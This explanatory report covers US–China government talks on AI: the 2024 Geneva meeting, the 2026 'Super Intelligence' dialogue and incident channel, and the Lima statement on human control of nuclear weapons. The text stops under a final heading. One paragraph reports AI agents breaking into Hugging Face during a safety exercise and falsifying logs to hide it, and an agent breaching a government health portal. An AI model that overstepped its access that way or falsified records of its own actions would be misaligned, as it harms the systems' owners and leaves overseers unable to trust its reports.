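# The US–China government dialogue on AI: military use, nuclear risk, model safety and misuse by non-state actors

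## What the dialogue is and what a reader needs to know first

The US–China dialogue on artificial intelligence is a set of talks between the two governments about the risks and benefits of AI. As of December 2026, it consists mostly of agreements on future steps. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed to hold the dialogue and open a communication channel for AI incidents, and both sides have reported that the leaders said people should stay in control of the technology. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the US side and He Lifeng, a vice premier, leads the Chinese side, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. As late as 17 November, public statements did not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

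Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because, he told reporters, it means fake. His administration therefore uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and a US official who speaks of an "SI incident" means an AI incident of any kind. Researchers have long used the term only for systems far beyond human ability.

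The September 2026 announcements describe the agenda only as "risks and benefits". Leaders, officials and scholars have repeatedly raised four subjects in their comments around the announcements.

- **Military AI**: weapons that act on their own, and software that advises commanders. An armed drone boat might mistake a coastguard vessel for an attacker and fire before any officer had looked at the picture.
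- **Nuclear command and control**: the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. A warning system that relies on AI might report missiles that do not exist and leave a president minutes to decide whether to retaliate.
- **The safety of frontier models**: a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
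- **Misuse by non-state actors**: criminal groups, terrorist groups or individuals not acting for a government. A handful of people might use a model to help them make a biological weapon, which once took an advanced state laboratory.

The four topics do not have equal standing. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, quotes him adding the testing of advanced models before release in a November speech. Military decisions came up between the leaders themselves that month. Nuclear command has the weakest claim to a place in the new dialogue, because that claim rests on a 2024 statement by Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, and neither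 government's September sentence about the dialogue mentions it.

### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it, but an agent can log in to accounts, send messages, delete files and buy things itself. Its mistakes therefore take effect directly, sometimes on computers in another country.

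An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The company behind a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and can cut off a user or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards. The timing of tests matters so much for open-weight models because, if testers find a dangerous ability after release, other people already have copies of the model.

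"Human control" means that a person, not a machine, makes a given decision. People disagree about how much that person must know and do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation meets the loosest definition, but probably no stricter one.

Much of what outsiders know about the talks comes from readouts, which are each government's own published accounts of a meeting. In a joint text, both governments agree on the wording, and either can hold the other to it. The September summit produced two readouts, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the sentences on AI from both, and they are nearly identical.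 But the American version has "SI" wherever the Chinese has "AI", even though the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Since the readouts differ even on the name of the subject, a point that appears in only one of them may not have been agreed by both governments.

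A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting its forces. The incident channel would be one. Another would be the memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which is separate from the AI channel. According to the Chinese ministry's list, the two militaries agreed in September to conclude the memorandum "as soon as possible".

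Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks, such as the dialogue that Bessent and He lead, are between officials only. Track 1.5 brings together officials and outside experts. Track 2 involves only experts, and nothing they say binds a government. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) describes Track 2 as a place where think tanks, scholars and retired officers can continue discussing risk assessment, ethical norms and decisions in a crisis, in the hope that officials will later adopt their ideas.

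### Chronology

- **15 November 2023**: Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside, California, agree that their governments will hold talks on AI.
- **14 May 2024**: Officials hold the first such talks in Geneva, as Xu and Yang (2024), in *Talks open window for cooperation*, reported.
- **16 November 2024**: Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
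- **13–15 May 2026**: Trump visits Beijing, and he and Xi agree to a dialogue between the governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- **24 September 2026**: China's Commerce Ministry announces that the two sides have held a first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).
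- **25 September 2026**: At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announces the SI Dialogue and the incident channel.
- **19 November 2026**: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; the next day Bessent says they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

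UDN reported on 21 November that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round.

### Why the two governments talk at all

A government can want a warning from a rival it does not trust. Suppose that an agent built by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test that goes wrong. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers but cannot quickly tell whether an intelligence agency ordered it. If China assumes the worst and strikes back, Washington, which ordered nothing, sees an unprovoked attack. A second text from Tsinghua CISS warns that where the major powers already distrust each other this deeply, people could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A call within the first hours to explain the accident could stop the escalation, provided that the other side believes the caller.

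The first half of that scenario has already happened elsewhere. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The victims were an AI company and a US ally, and neither case set off an international crisis. No one knows whether the outcome would have been the same if the victim had been a Chinese ministry.

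Mythos, an AI model with powerful cyber capabilities, also moved the two governments closer together in the spring of 2026. Its developer, the American company Anthropic, had given only limited access to it. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of short comments by specialists, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials were sceptical at first, seeing Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting Chinese users out. Later they began to worry that American firms could build strong cyber tools and deny them to China while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems stayed exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to seek rules on misuse and on communication in a crisis. She is an outside analyst, not a Chinese official, but her account explains why Beijing might have wanted a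 meeting in May despite its suspicions in April.

American officials have a matching complaint. Bessent told CNBC in November that foreign models, which he called "predominantly Chinese", were multiplying, and that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). That claim is too sweeping, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models from an American company. But the underlying concern is still valid, because an attacker who downloads an open-weight model can use it without anyone's permission, whichever country it came from.

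The two governments' interests are closest on stopping small groups from misusing AI. Neither gains if a few individuals acquire the means to make a pathogen, and an outbreak would spread beyond the country where it began. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that Xi said at the White House in September that the two countries should work together to prevent misuse and abuse of AI.

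### Where the two countries stand

The United States leads in AI, but the size of its lead and how to measure it are debatable. Trump told reporters on 26 September that the country was ahead by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people said two. He gave this estimate while explaining why he would not share technology, and he named no model or test to support it. The lag of Chinese open-weight models is a separate, narrower measure. Outsiders can measure it themselves, because anyone can download such a model and run it on the same problems as an American one.

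Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He doesn't estimate the lead in months. China's belief may matter more to the talks than the exact size of the lead, because a country that had given up the race would have less to hide and less to lose from a shared rule.

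The American side claims a longer lead in chips. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them. The most advanced American chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence was the H200, which The Straits Times describes as the second tier of Nvidia's range. Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of orders for it, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own supply. Lee had given a fuller explanation in May, saying that China's leading AI firms wanted the computing power, but officials concerned with security feared a deeper dependence on American technology and slowed the purchases. The small number of orders is therefore poor evidence that Chinese firms have little need for the chips.

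### Why agreement is hard

Both governments treat AI as a source of future power, and Trump has put it most bluntly. "But whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters after returning from Shenzhen. In September he had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not share its work with others. Lee writes that the Chinese government sees agents as a chance to leapfrog, and will probably regulate them while speeding up their deployment. A shared limit looks to the leading country like a way for the other to catch up, while the country behind has reason to suspect that the limit would keep it there.

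The US–China rivalry continues alongside the meetings. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls, the rules that limit which chips and computing services Chinese users can obtain. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

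The leaders also describe the goal differently. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, while Xi said at the White House that there was a responsibility to keep AI development always under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November Trump told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Around the same time, he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. These remarks can be consistent if "moderate" regulations are ones each country writes for itself, but a Chinese negotiator would still have to guess which remark will guide American policy in the near term.

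Limits on AI would also be harder to inspect than limits on nuclear missiles. During the Cold War each superpower could count the other's missile silos by satellite. An AI model is a file, which its owner can copy in secret and alter overnight, and a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what runs inside. Access to the model itself would help only in part, because it would not show whether a person really approves a strike. That depends on how an army has set up its software and trained its officers, which no military wants to show to an opponent it is preparing to fight. Even a report of a single incident can show the other side where a network is weak. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the incident channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive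 information.

Bessent's answer is that safety and competition are separate matters. He said there is "nothing to do with competition" in a rule that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, argues from the Chinese side for practical cooperation alongside the rivalry. They have a point about promises, since a government can promise to keep a person in the decision and still build the strongest models it can. But checking such a promise requires access that rivals refuse each other. Specialists who expect little from the talks tend to recommend exchanges that don't need this access. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic first step was a conversation about how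 each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do within its own system to reduce them.

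## The official talks: Geneva in 2024 and the new dialogue of 2026

The agreement Trump and Xi reached in Beijing in May 2026 began their governments' second attempt at official talks on AI, after a first attempt that produced one meeting.

### One meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials then took six months to arrange them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Thailand in January 2024 and said afterwards that the two sides would meet within a few months. Before the talks, Magnier reported in *Nuclear weapons and poison pills* that both governments were uneasy about what AI could do to warfare, but wary of any limit on their own forces that might give the other an advantage. Officials had yet to settle what the talks would cover, but experts from the two countries were already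 discussing military questions in unofficial meetings. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who took part, told Magnier that participants were trying to define an autonomous weapon and work out what a "human in the loop" would mean for weapons of mass destruction.

According to *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024), the two governments agreed to discuss areas of concern and share their domestic approaches to AI risk and governance, with an emphasis on the safety of advanced systems.

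Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The two governments published separate accounts of the talks and no joint text. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI sector, and it called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology.

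American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology controls were not open to negotiation, so the talks could not settle China's main grievance. The American complaint concerned conduct that Beijing was unlikely to admit to. The two sides could still exchange views on safety without settling either complaint, but neither gained anything that it would have lost by letting the talks lapse.

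No second round followed, and the reasons can only be inferred. Timing was probably part of it, since Americans elected a new president less than six months after Geneva and Biden's officials left in January 2025. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on their statement about human control of nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a 2026 newsletter issue on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting with producing that statement. The order of events is consistent with that claim, but the presidents made the statement at a separate summit and might have reached it without Geneva. According to the newsletter, the two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

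### From Beijing to New York

Members of China's policy community called for the talks to restart before the leaders took up the idea. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, called for the official talks to resume. A month later, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Just before Trump arrived in Beijing in May, the official *People's Daily* described AI safety, like climate change, as a challenge the two countries shared.

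The leaders agreed to a dialogue, but the two governments described it differently. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, told reporters on 19 May that Trump and Xi had had constructive exchanges on AI and that their governments would hold a dialogue, Xinhua reported. He gave no subject, format or date. Bessent ranked talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment, and said they would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a broader purpose in an interview before the summit. He wanted the two countries to race to the top on safety and to "check brakes before setting off".

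Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, a schedule the Chinese side never confirmed. They began after about eighteen weeks. On 21 July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, and that Bessent would lead for the United States. Four of Reuters' sources named him, but neither the White House nor the Treasury answered the Examiner's questions. Meanwhile, the two governments gave each other new grounds for suspicion. According to the same article, the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to shut off two of its most capable models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, and was considering restrictions on American companies that used Chinese open-weight models. Triolo, a technology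 analyst, told Reuters that a first meeting would probably solve no major problem. He thought the officials might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

The meeting was part of a round of trade talks. On Sunday 20 September, He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, which says that the teams also discussed it. Bessent gave reporters much more detail. According to *قبل قمة ترمب وشي* (2026), in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, he said that the two sides had discussed setting up a new dialogue, with a focus on national security and a system for notifying each other of incidents. By his account, the officials spent at least part of the first session planning the dialogue itself. The newspaper added that Beijing's position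 on the American proposal was unclear.

He and Bessent met again in Washington on 23 September. The next day He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, announced that the two men had held the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The spokesman mentioned several points of consensus from the round but did not explain them, as World Journal's *美中經貿磋商達多項共識 就AI首次對話*, a Chinese-language report, noted. The ministry gave more details on 28 September, after Xi had gone home. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* quotes it as saying that He and Bessent would establish the dialogue as heads of the trade teams. The ministry counted the agreement on AI among the results of the trade round.

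Trump and Xi announced on 25 and 26 September what their trade negotiators had worked out during the preceding week. Xi said at the White House on 24 September that the two sides could "continue" their AI dialogue, in the translation published by ChinaTechNews, which makes sense only if he counted the New York session as its start. Some later accounts did not count that session. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) puts the first talks in November.

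### The two September texts

The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, Washington time, and the Chinese government published its English list of results the next day. Each text has three sentences on AI, and the two versions differ in small ways besides the name.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
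| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The verbs in the second row differ slightly. The dialogue already exists in the American version, while in the Chinese version the two sides have agreed to create it. The difference probably reflects drafting habits rather than a dispute, since China's own Commerce Ministry said that a first session had taken place.

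The difference between "by" and "in" could have caused more trouble. The American text's "by November" can mean before the month begins or no later than its end, whereas the Chinese text's "in November" means within the month. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) followed the Chinese wording. The Commerce Ministry said the next round would take place before the end of November, which is compatible with the Chinese text and with the looser reading of the American one. A meeting in the last week of November would therefore fit every version, unless "by November" is read as before the month begins.

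The American phrase also did not make clear what kind of meeting the governments had in mind. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took "the next exchange" as an apparent reference to the presidents' own meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Commerce Ministry's account suggests a meeting of the trade teams instead, because it puts the dialogue under He and Bessent. If the leaders' meeting counted, the two governments could say that they had kept the date even if no officials had met to discuss AI.

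Both texts omit most of what a reader would need to judge the agreement. They do not list the agencies that will attend or specify what the exchanges should produce. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a "regular" dialogue, but the governments committed in writing to one further exchange. Stan also points out that the White House did not define an incident. In New York the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. That threshold does not appear in either published sentence, and it is unclear whether the Chinese side rejected it or the drafters left it for later. Berkowitz found it equally unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

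The same White House fact sheet was more precise about trade than about AI. It reported consensus on easier tariff treatment for US$30 billion of goods in each direction, and Chinese plans to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. Outsiders can check the coal purchases against customs data. The only detail in the AI passage that they could check is the date of the next exchange, and only if one of the governments announces the meeting.

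### "Super intelligence" and where the talks should lead

The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on the new name, but Trump's own account was more modest. He wrote after the talks that Xi, like almost everyone else, "seemed to like" it. That could describe a polite reaction, which would not amount to an agreement between two governments.

China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The article quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, who said that China attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". The spokesperson added that, as the technology developed, all parties could hold discussions and seek consensus. The statement leans towards a denial, because officials who had already agreed on a term would have no need to call it the other side's wording or speak of seeking consensus. The ministry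 also used "artificial intelligence" throughout, as Xinhua did in its reports on the leaders' November meeting.

China avoided a dispute by respecting the wording without adopting it, and could still join the dialogue under its own name for it. Trump had said that all US documents would use his term, so the Chinese could not have talked him out of it, and an open refusal might have soured a visit that both leaders wanted to present as a success. The two texts otherwise match, so the different names do not seem to hide a disagreement about which technology the dialogue covers. The difficulty would come later, if officials tried to draft definitions in a joint text. Researchers already used the term in an older, narrower sense, so a Chinese lawyer could reasonably ask whether a rule about "SI" applied to the models that exist now.

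The two governments disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that the United States was committed to dialogue but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology. On 28 September Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an important pathway towards AI that benefits everyone, and in the same answer argued for a central role for the United Nations in a "fairer and more equitable" system of global governance, Anadolu Agency reported. China had said much the same about the UN after Geneva. Guo thus treats the bilateral talks as a step towards wider rules, which is the outcome Kratsios wants to prevent. Officials can exchange views without settling this disagreement,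 but they would have to confront it if one side proposed taking an agreed text to the UN, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS has already suggested doing with the 2024 nuclear statement.

### Bessent's speech and the November session

Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit organisation in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He again mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents, and warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries'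 differences.

The speech is the fullest public statement of an agenda by either of the two men in charge, and it differs from Bessent's earlier statements. In May he gave one purpose, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. After the September talks he added protocols for threats such as uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities. The passages that the Straits Times and Sputnik quote from the November speech emphasize testing and human judgement instead. The list may have grown because the talks were going well, or it may just reflect the administration's focus that month. Bessent said that he "expected" the exchange on testing, which does not commit China to anything, and the joint wording from September does not mention testing.

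Preparations for the next session were under way by then. UDN reported that the two teams had held several rounds of discussion, in person and online, about the agenda, the participants and the topics. These discussions took place through the trade consultation mechanism. On 17 November, two days before the leaders' meeting, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control. The readout includes an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but no reference to a session of the AI dialogue or to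 progress on the incident channel. The agreement that Bessent reported from the trip, to keep humans involved in military decisions, also came from the presidents' conversation.

The session between officials is therefore a separate matter. UDN gave 27 November as the confirmed date but did not name an official who had confirmed it, and it remains unclear whether the two teams met that day. If they did, they met three days before the deadline in the Chinese wording of September.

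### Trade officials in place of diplomats

In Geneva, a White House security official and a State Department envoy represented the United States, and the head of a Foreign Ministry department represented China. In 2026 the representatives were a cabinet secretary and a vice premier whose main business is tariffs. Neither government has publicly explained the change in detail, but some of its advantages are clear.

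Bessent and He Lifeng are more senior than the officials who met in Geneva. Bessent travelled with Trump to the Shenzhen summit, and He ranks far above a department head in the Chinese government. A proposal they both accept passes through few layers before it reaches the presidents, whereas Yang Tao, Center and Chhabra would have had to send theirs up through several. The trade teams were also meeting already. September's consultations were their eighth round, so they only had to add AI to an existing agenda. After Geneva, officials would have had to arrange a second meeting from scratch, during an American election year.

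The trade track also gives both governments a reason to turn up. In September Bessent and He extended the tariff truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and discussed a larger trade agreement. Neither government wants to be the one to break off talks while that agreement is pending. But if the truce collapsed, officials who stopped meeting about tariffs would also stop meeting about AI, perhaps when mistrust was highest. A separate AI dialogue with its own staff would take longer to set up but would be less exposed to trade disputes.

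In September, Greer said that the talks on the AI mechanism had not covered export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. China had complained about the American chip restrictions in Geneva. Leaving them out protects the safety discussion from a dispute that could take it over, but it also means that China gets no hearing in the dialogue for its oldest grievance about AI, even though economic officials now lead the talks. Bessent could not settle the matter alone in any case, because the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, administers the controls. In November, Bessent had to play down differences between the Treasury and Commerce over chip restrictions that he himself had voiced, The Straits Times reported.

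The two militaries are the largest absence. Xinhua's account of the New York session names He, Bessent and Greer, but nobody from either country's armed forces. The Treasury has expertise in sanctions, banking and cybercrime against financial firms, but it does not write rules for American commanders. The National Security Council, which sent Chhabra to Geneva, is at least meant to bring the Pentagon and other departments to a common position. China's Commerce Ministry has no authority over the People's Liberation Army, which answers to a Central Military Commission chaired by Xi.

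That gap limits what the dialogue can do about its own agenda. Bessent's department cannot carry out the understanding on military decisions that he announced in November, because the defence establishments would have to turn it into orders, training and software requirements. The two militaries plan a memorandum on crisis communication, but CBS News found the Chinese statement light on details, and neither government tied the memorandum to AI. Asharq Al-Awsat expected later rounds of the AI talks to reach harder subjects, including AI in weapons. If they do, Bessent and He will need to bring in defence officials, over whom neither has authority.

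The two sides will also need technical people. In 2024 Xu and Sun argued that foreign policy and military specialists dominated the unofficial US–China meetings on AI, which included too few scientists and company engineers. They wrote that scientists could identify problems diplomats would miss and keep a discussion on benchmarks and testing protocols when it risked turning political. Their advice fits the 2026 format at least as well, because an exchange on how to test a model before release is of little use unless people who run such tests take part. UDN reported that the two sides had discussed who would take part in November, but it gave no names.

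### What further talks could yield

Some former American officials think the talks are worth holding even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made this argument at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She said Washington gets "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures, by talking with Chinese officials. She argued that a government that shuts itself out loses the chance to understand the other side's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

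The first part of her argument is strong. A Chinese official who repeatedly asks about one type of accident reveals something about what worries Beijing, whatever China's formal answers to American questions are. The remark about exploiting weaknesses is harder to reconcile with talks about safety. Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to describe their failures in general terms or not at all. American officials have the same incentive. If the talks are mainly a way to collect information, each delegation could end up reciting what its government has already published.

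Sceptics can point out that the summits have produced little so far. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), an analysis by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals in the May meeting, and CBS News reported no major breakthrough in September. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group welcomed the continued talks but told reporters that cooperation on AI remained limited, because trust was low and Beijing believed that Washington wanted to contain China's AI industry. That belief has some basis, as does Washington's matching belief about Beijing. In September Trump dismissed warnings about existential danger from AI as a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese state-backed media attacked similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive as fearmongering that would help the United States.

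One can argue that the September result is already close to the most the two governments will accept, because US officials have publicly refused much of what would make the dialogue more substantial. Greer kept export controls out of it, Trump ruled out sharing the technology, and Kratsios rejected anything that resembles international control. On this view, the two sides have agreed to the part that requires no concessions, a meeting and a telephone line, and further rounds will mostly confirm that agreement.

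The refusals do not rule out every proposal. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar, wrote just before the May summit that a sweeping framework was unrealistic. She proposed narrower work: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises run jointly or in parallel, and a common vocabulary for risks. None of this would require the United States to sell China chips or accept a global regulator. The two sides could agree on a vocabulary without revealing their models' weaknesses, and Triolo thought in July that the officials might begin with that. They have not yet published an agreed definition of a frontier model or of an incident.

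## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest limit on a use of AI that both governments have published predates the new dialogue. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Those words appear in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). They concern the moment when a leader decides, but armed forces have more reason to use AI in the minutes before, when they have to work out whether an attack is happening.

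### The wording and how it came about

China published two accounts of the meeting, a main readout and a spokesperson's overview. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* presents the main readout alongside the American text. The main readout uses "stressed" where the White House text and the overview use "affirmed". It also omits a sentence on developing military AI prudently and responsibly, which the other two include. China therefore accepted that sentence but gave it less prominence than the one on nuclear weapons.

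The official sentence on nuclear weapons does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" in any of these versions. Readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding lines, which deal with AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added "instead of AI" after "human control", and Sullivan described the subject the same way, so the two sides do not seem to have disagreed about the meaning. The verb "maintain" matters more because it implies that people already control the decision in both countries, and therefore required no change from either government.

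The agreement took at least a year. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the two sides had not reached it at Woodside. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) mentions months of reported resistance before Lima. In September 2024, about sixty governments, including the United States, endorsed a document on military AI at a conference in Seoul, but China declined. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed Beijing's mind, he said the Chinese would have to answer that.

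The wording may partly explain why China accepted the Lima statement but not the Seoul document. The Seoul document called for human control and involvement for every action critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States had promised the same in a joint paper in 2022. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, which made it easier to accept for a government that did not want to discuss its warning systems. China could have had other reasons to stay out of the Seoul text, such as a dislike of the forum.

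The statement has no legal force. The presidents signed nothing, the two governments issued it in separate accounts, and it affirms a need without promising any action. It gives no role to courts or inspectors. Sullivan called it a basic principle to build from. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would give a machine control of nuclear weapons, and worried more that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries found it hard or impossible to agree on "basically anything in those spaces". Asked whether Trump's team would carry the agreement forward, he said he had no assurances. Renshaw and Hunnicutt, who covered the meeting for Reuters, wrote that it was unclear whether anything further would follow.

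### From the sensor to the missile

Nuclear command and control runs through six stages, and AI could enter at each of them.

| Stage | What happens | Where AI could enter | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and warning | Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket launch and radars track what follows | Software separates launches from fires, sunlight and faults | No |
| Assessment | Duty officers judge whether it is an attack, how large, and by whom | Software merges the data and estimates how likely an attack is | No |
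| Advice | Commanders brief the leader and set out the options | A model drafts or ranks the options and predicts the enemy's reply | No |
| Order | The leader decides | Software decides, or launches when preset conditions occur | Yes |
| Transmission | Communications systems carry a coded order to the crews, who check that it is genuine | Software reroutes messages around damage or checks the codes | Unclear |
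| Delivery | Crews launch, and the weapon flies to its target | Software steers the weapon or picks among targets | Unclear |

A president would plainly depart from what he had affirmed if he let software order a nuclear strike, but not if he approved whatever it recommended. Suppose two leaders face the same radar data. One sees a screen that puts the chance of an attack at 97% and recommends a launch within six minutes. The other sees the radar tracks themselves, with a note that one of the two radars shows nothing. Both make a human decision in the sense of the Lima sentence, though the software's presentation leaves the first leader very little to decide.

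The last two stages are harder to classify. If the receiving software wrongly accepted a forged order, crews would fire without any leader having decided. Both governments would surely call that a loss of human control, but the sentence refers to the decision, not to its transmission. How to classify delivery depends largely on the weapon. A ballistic missile flies to coordinates that people chose in advance, but a slower weapon that could wait near a coast and select its own target would be making part of the decision.

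The sentence also does not specify when the person must decide. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership in Moscow. According to most accounts, the final step was left to a few officers in a bunker. Under the Lima wording, a leader who switched on a fully automatic version in peacetime could still claim to have made the decision himself, years in advance.

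### What an alarm is worth

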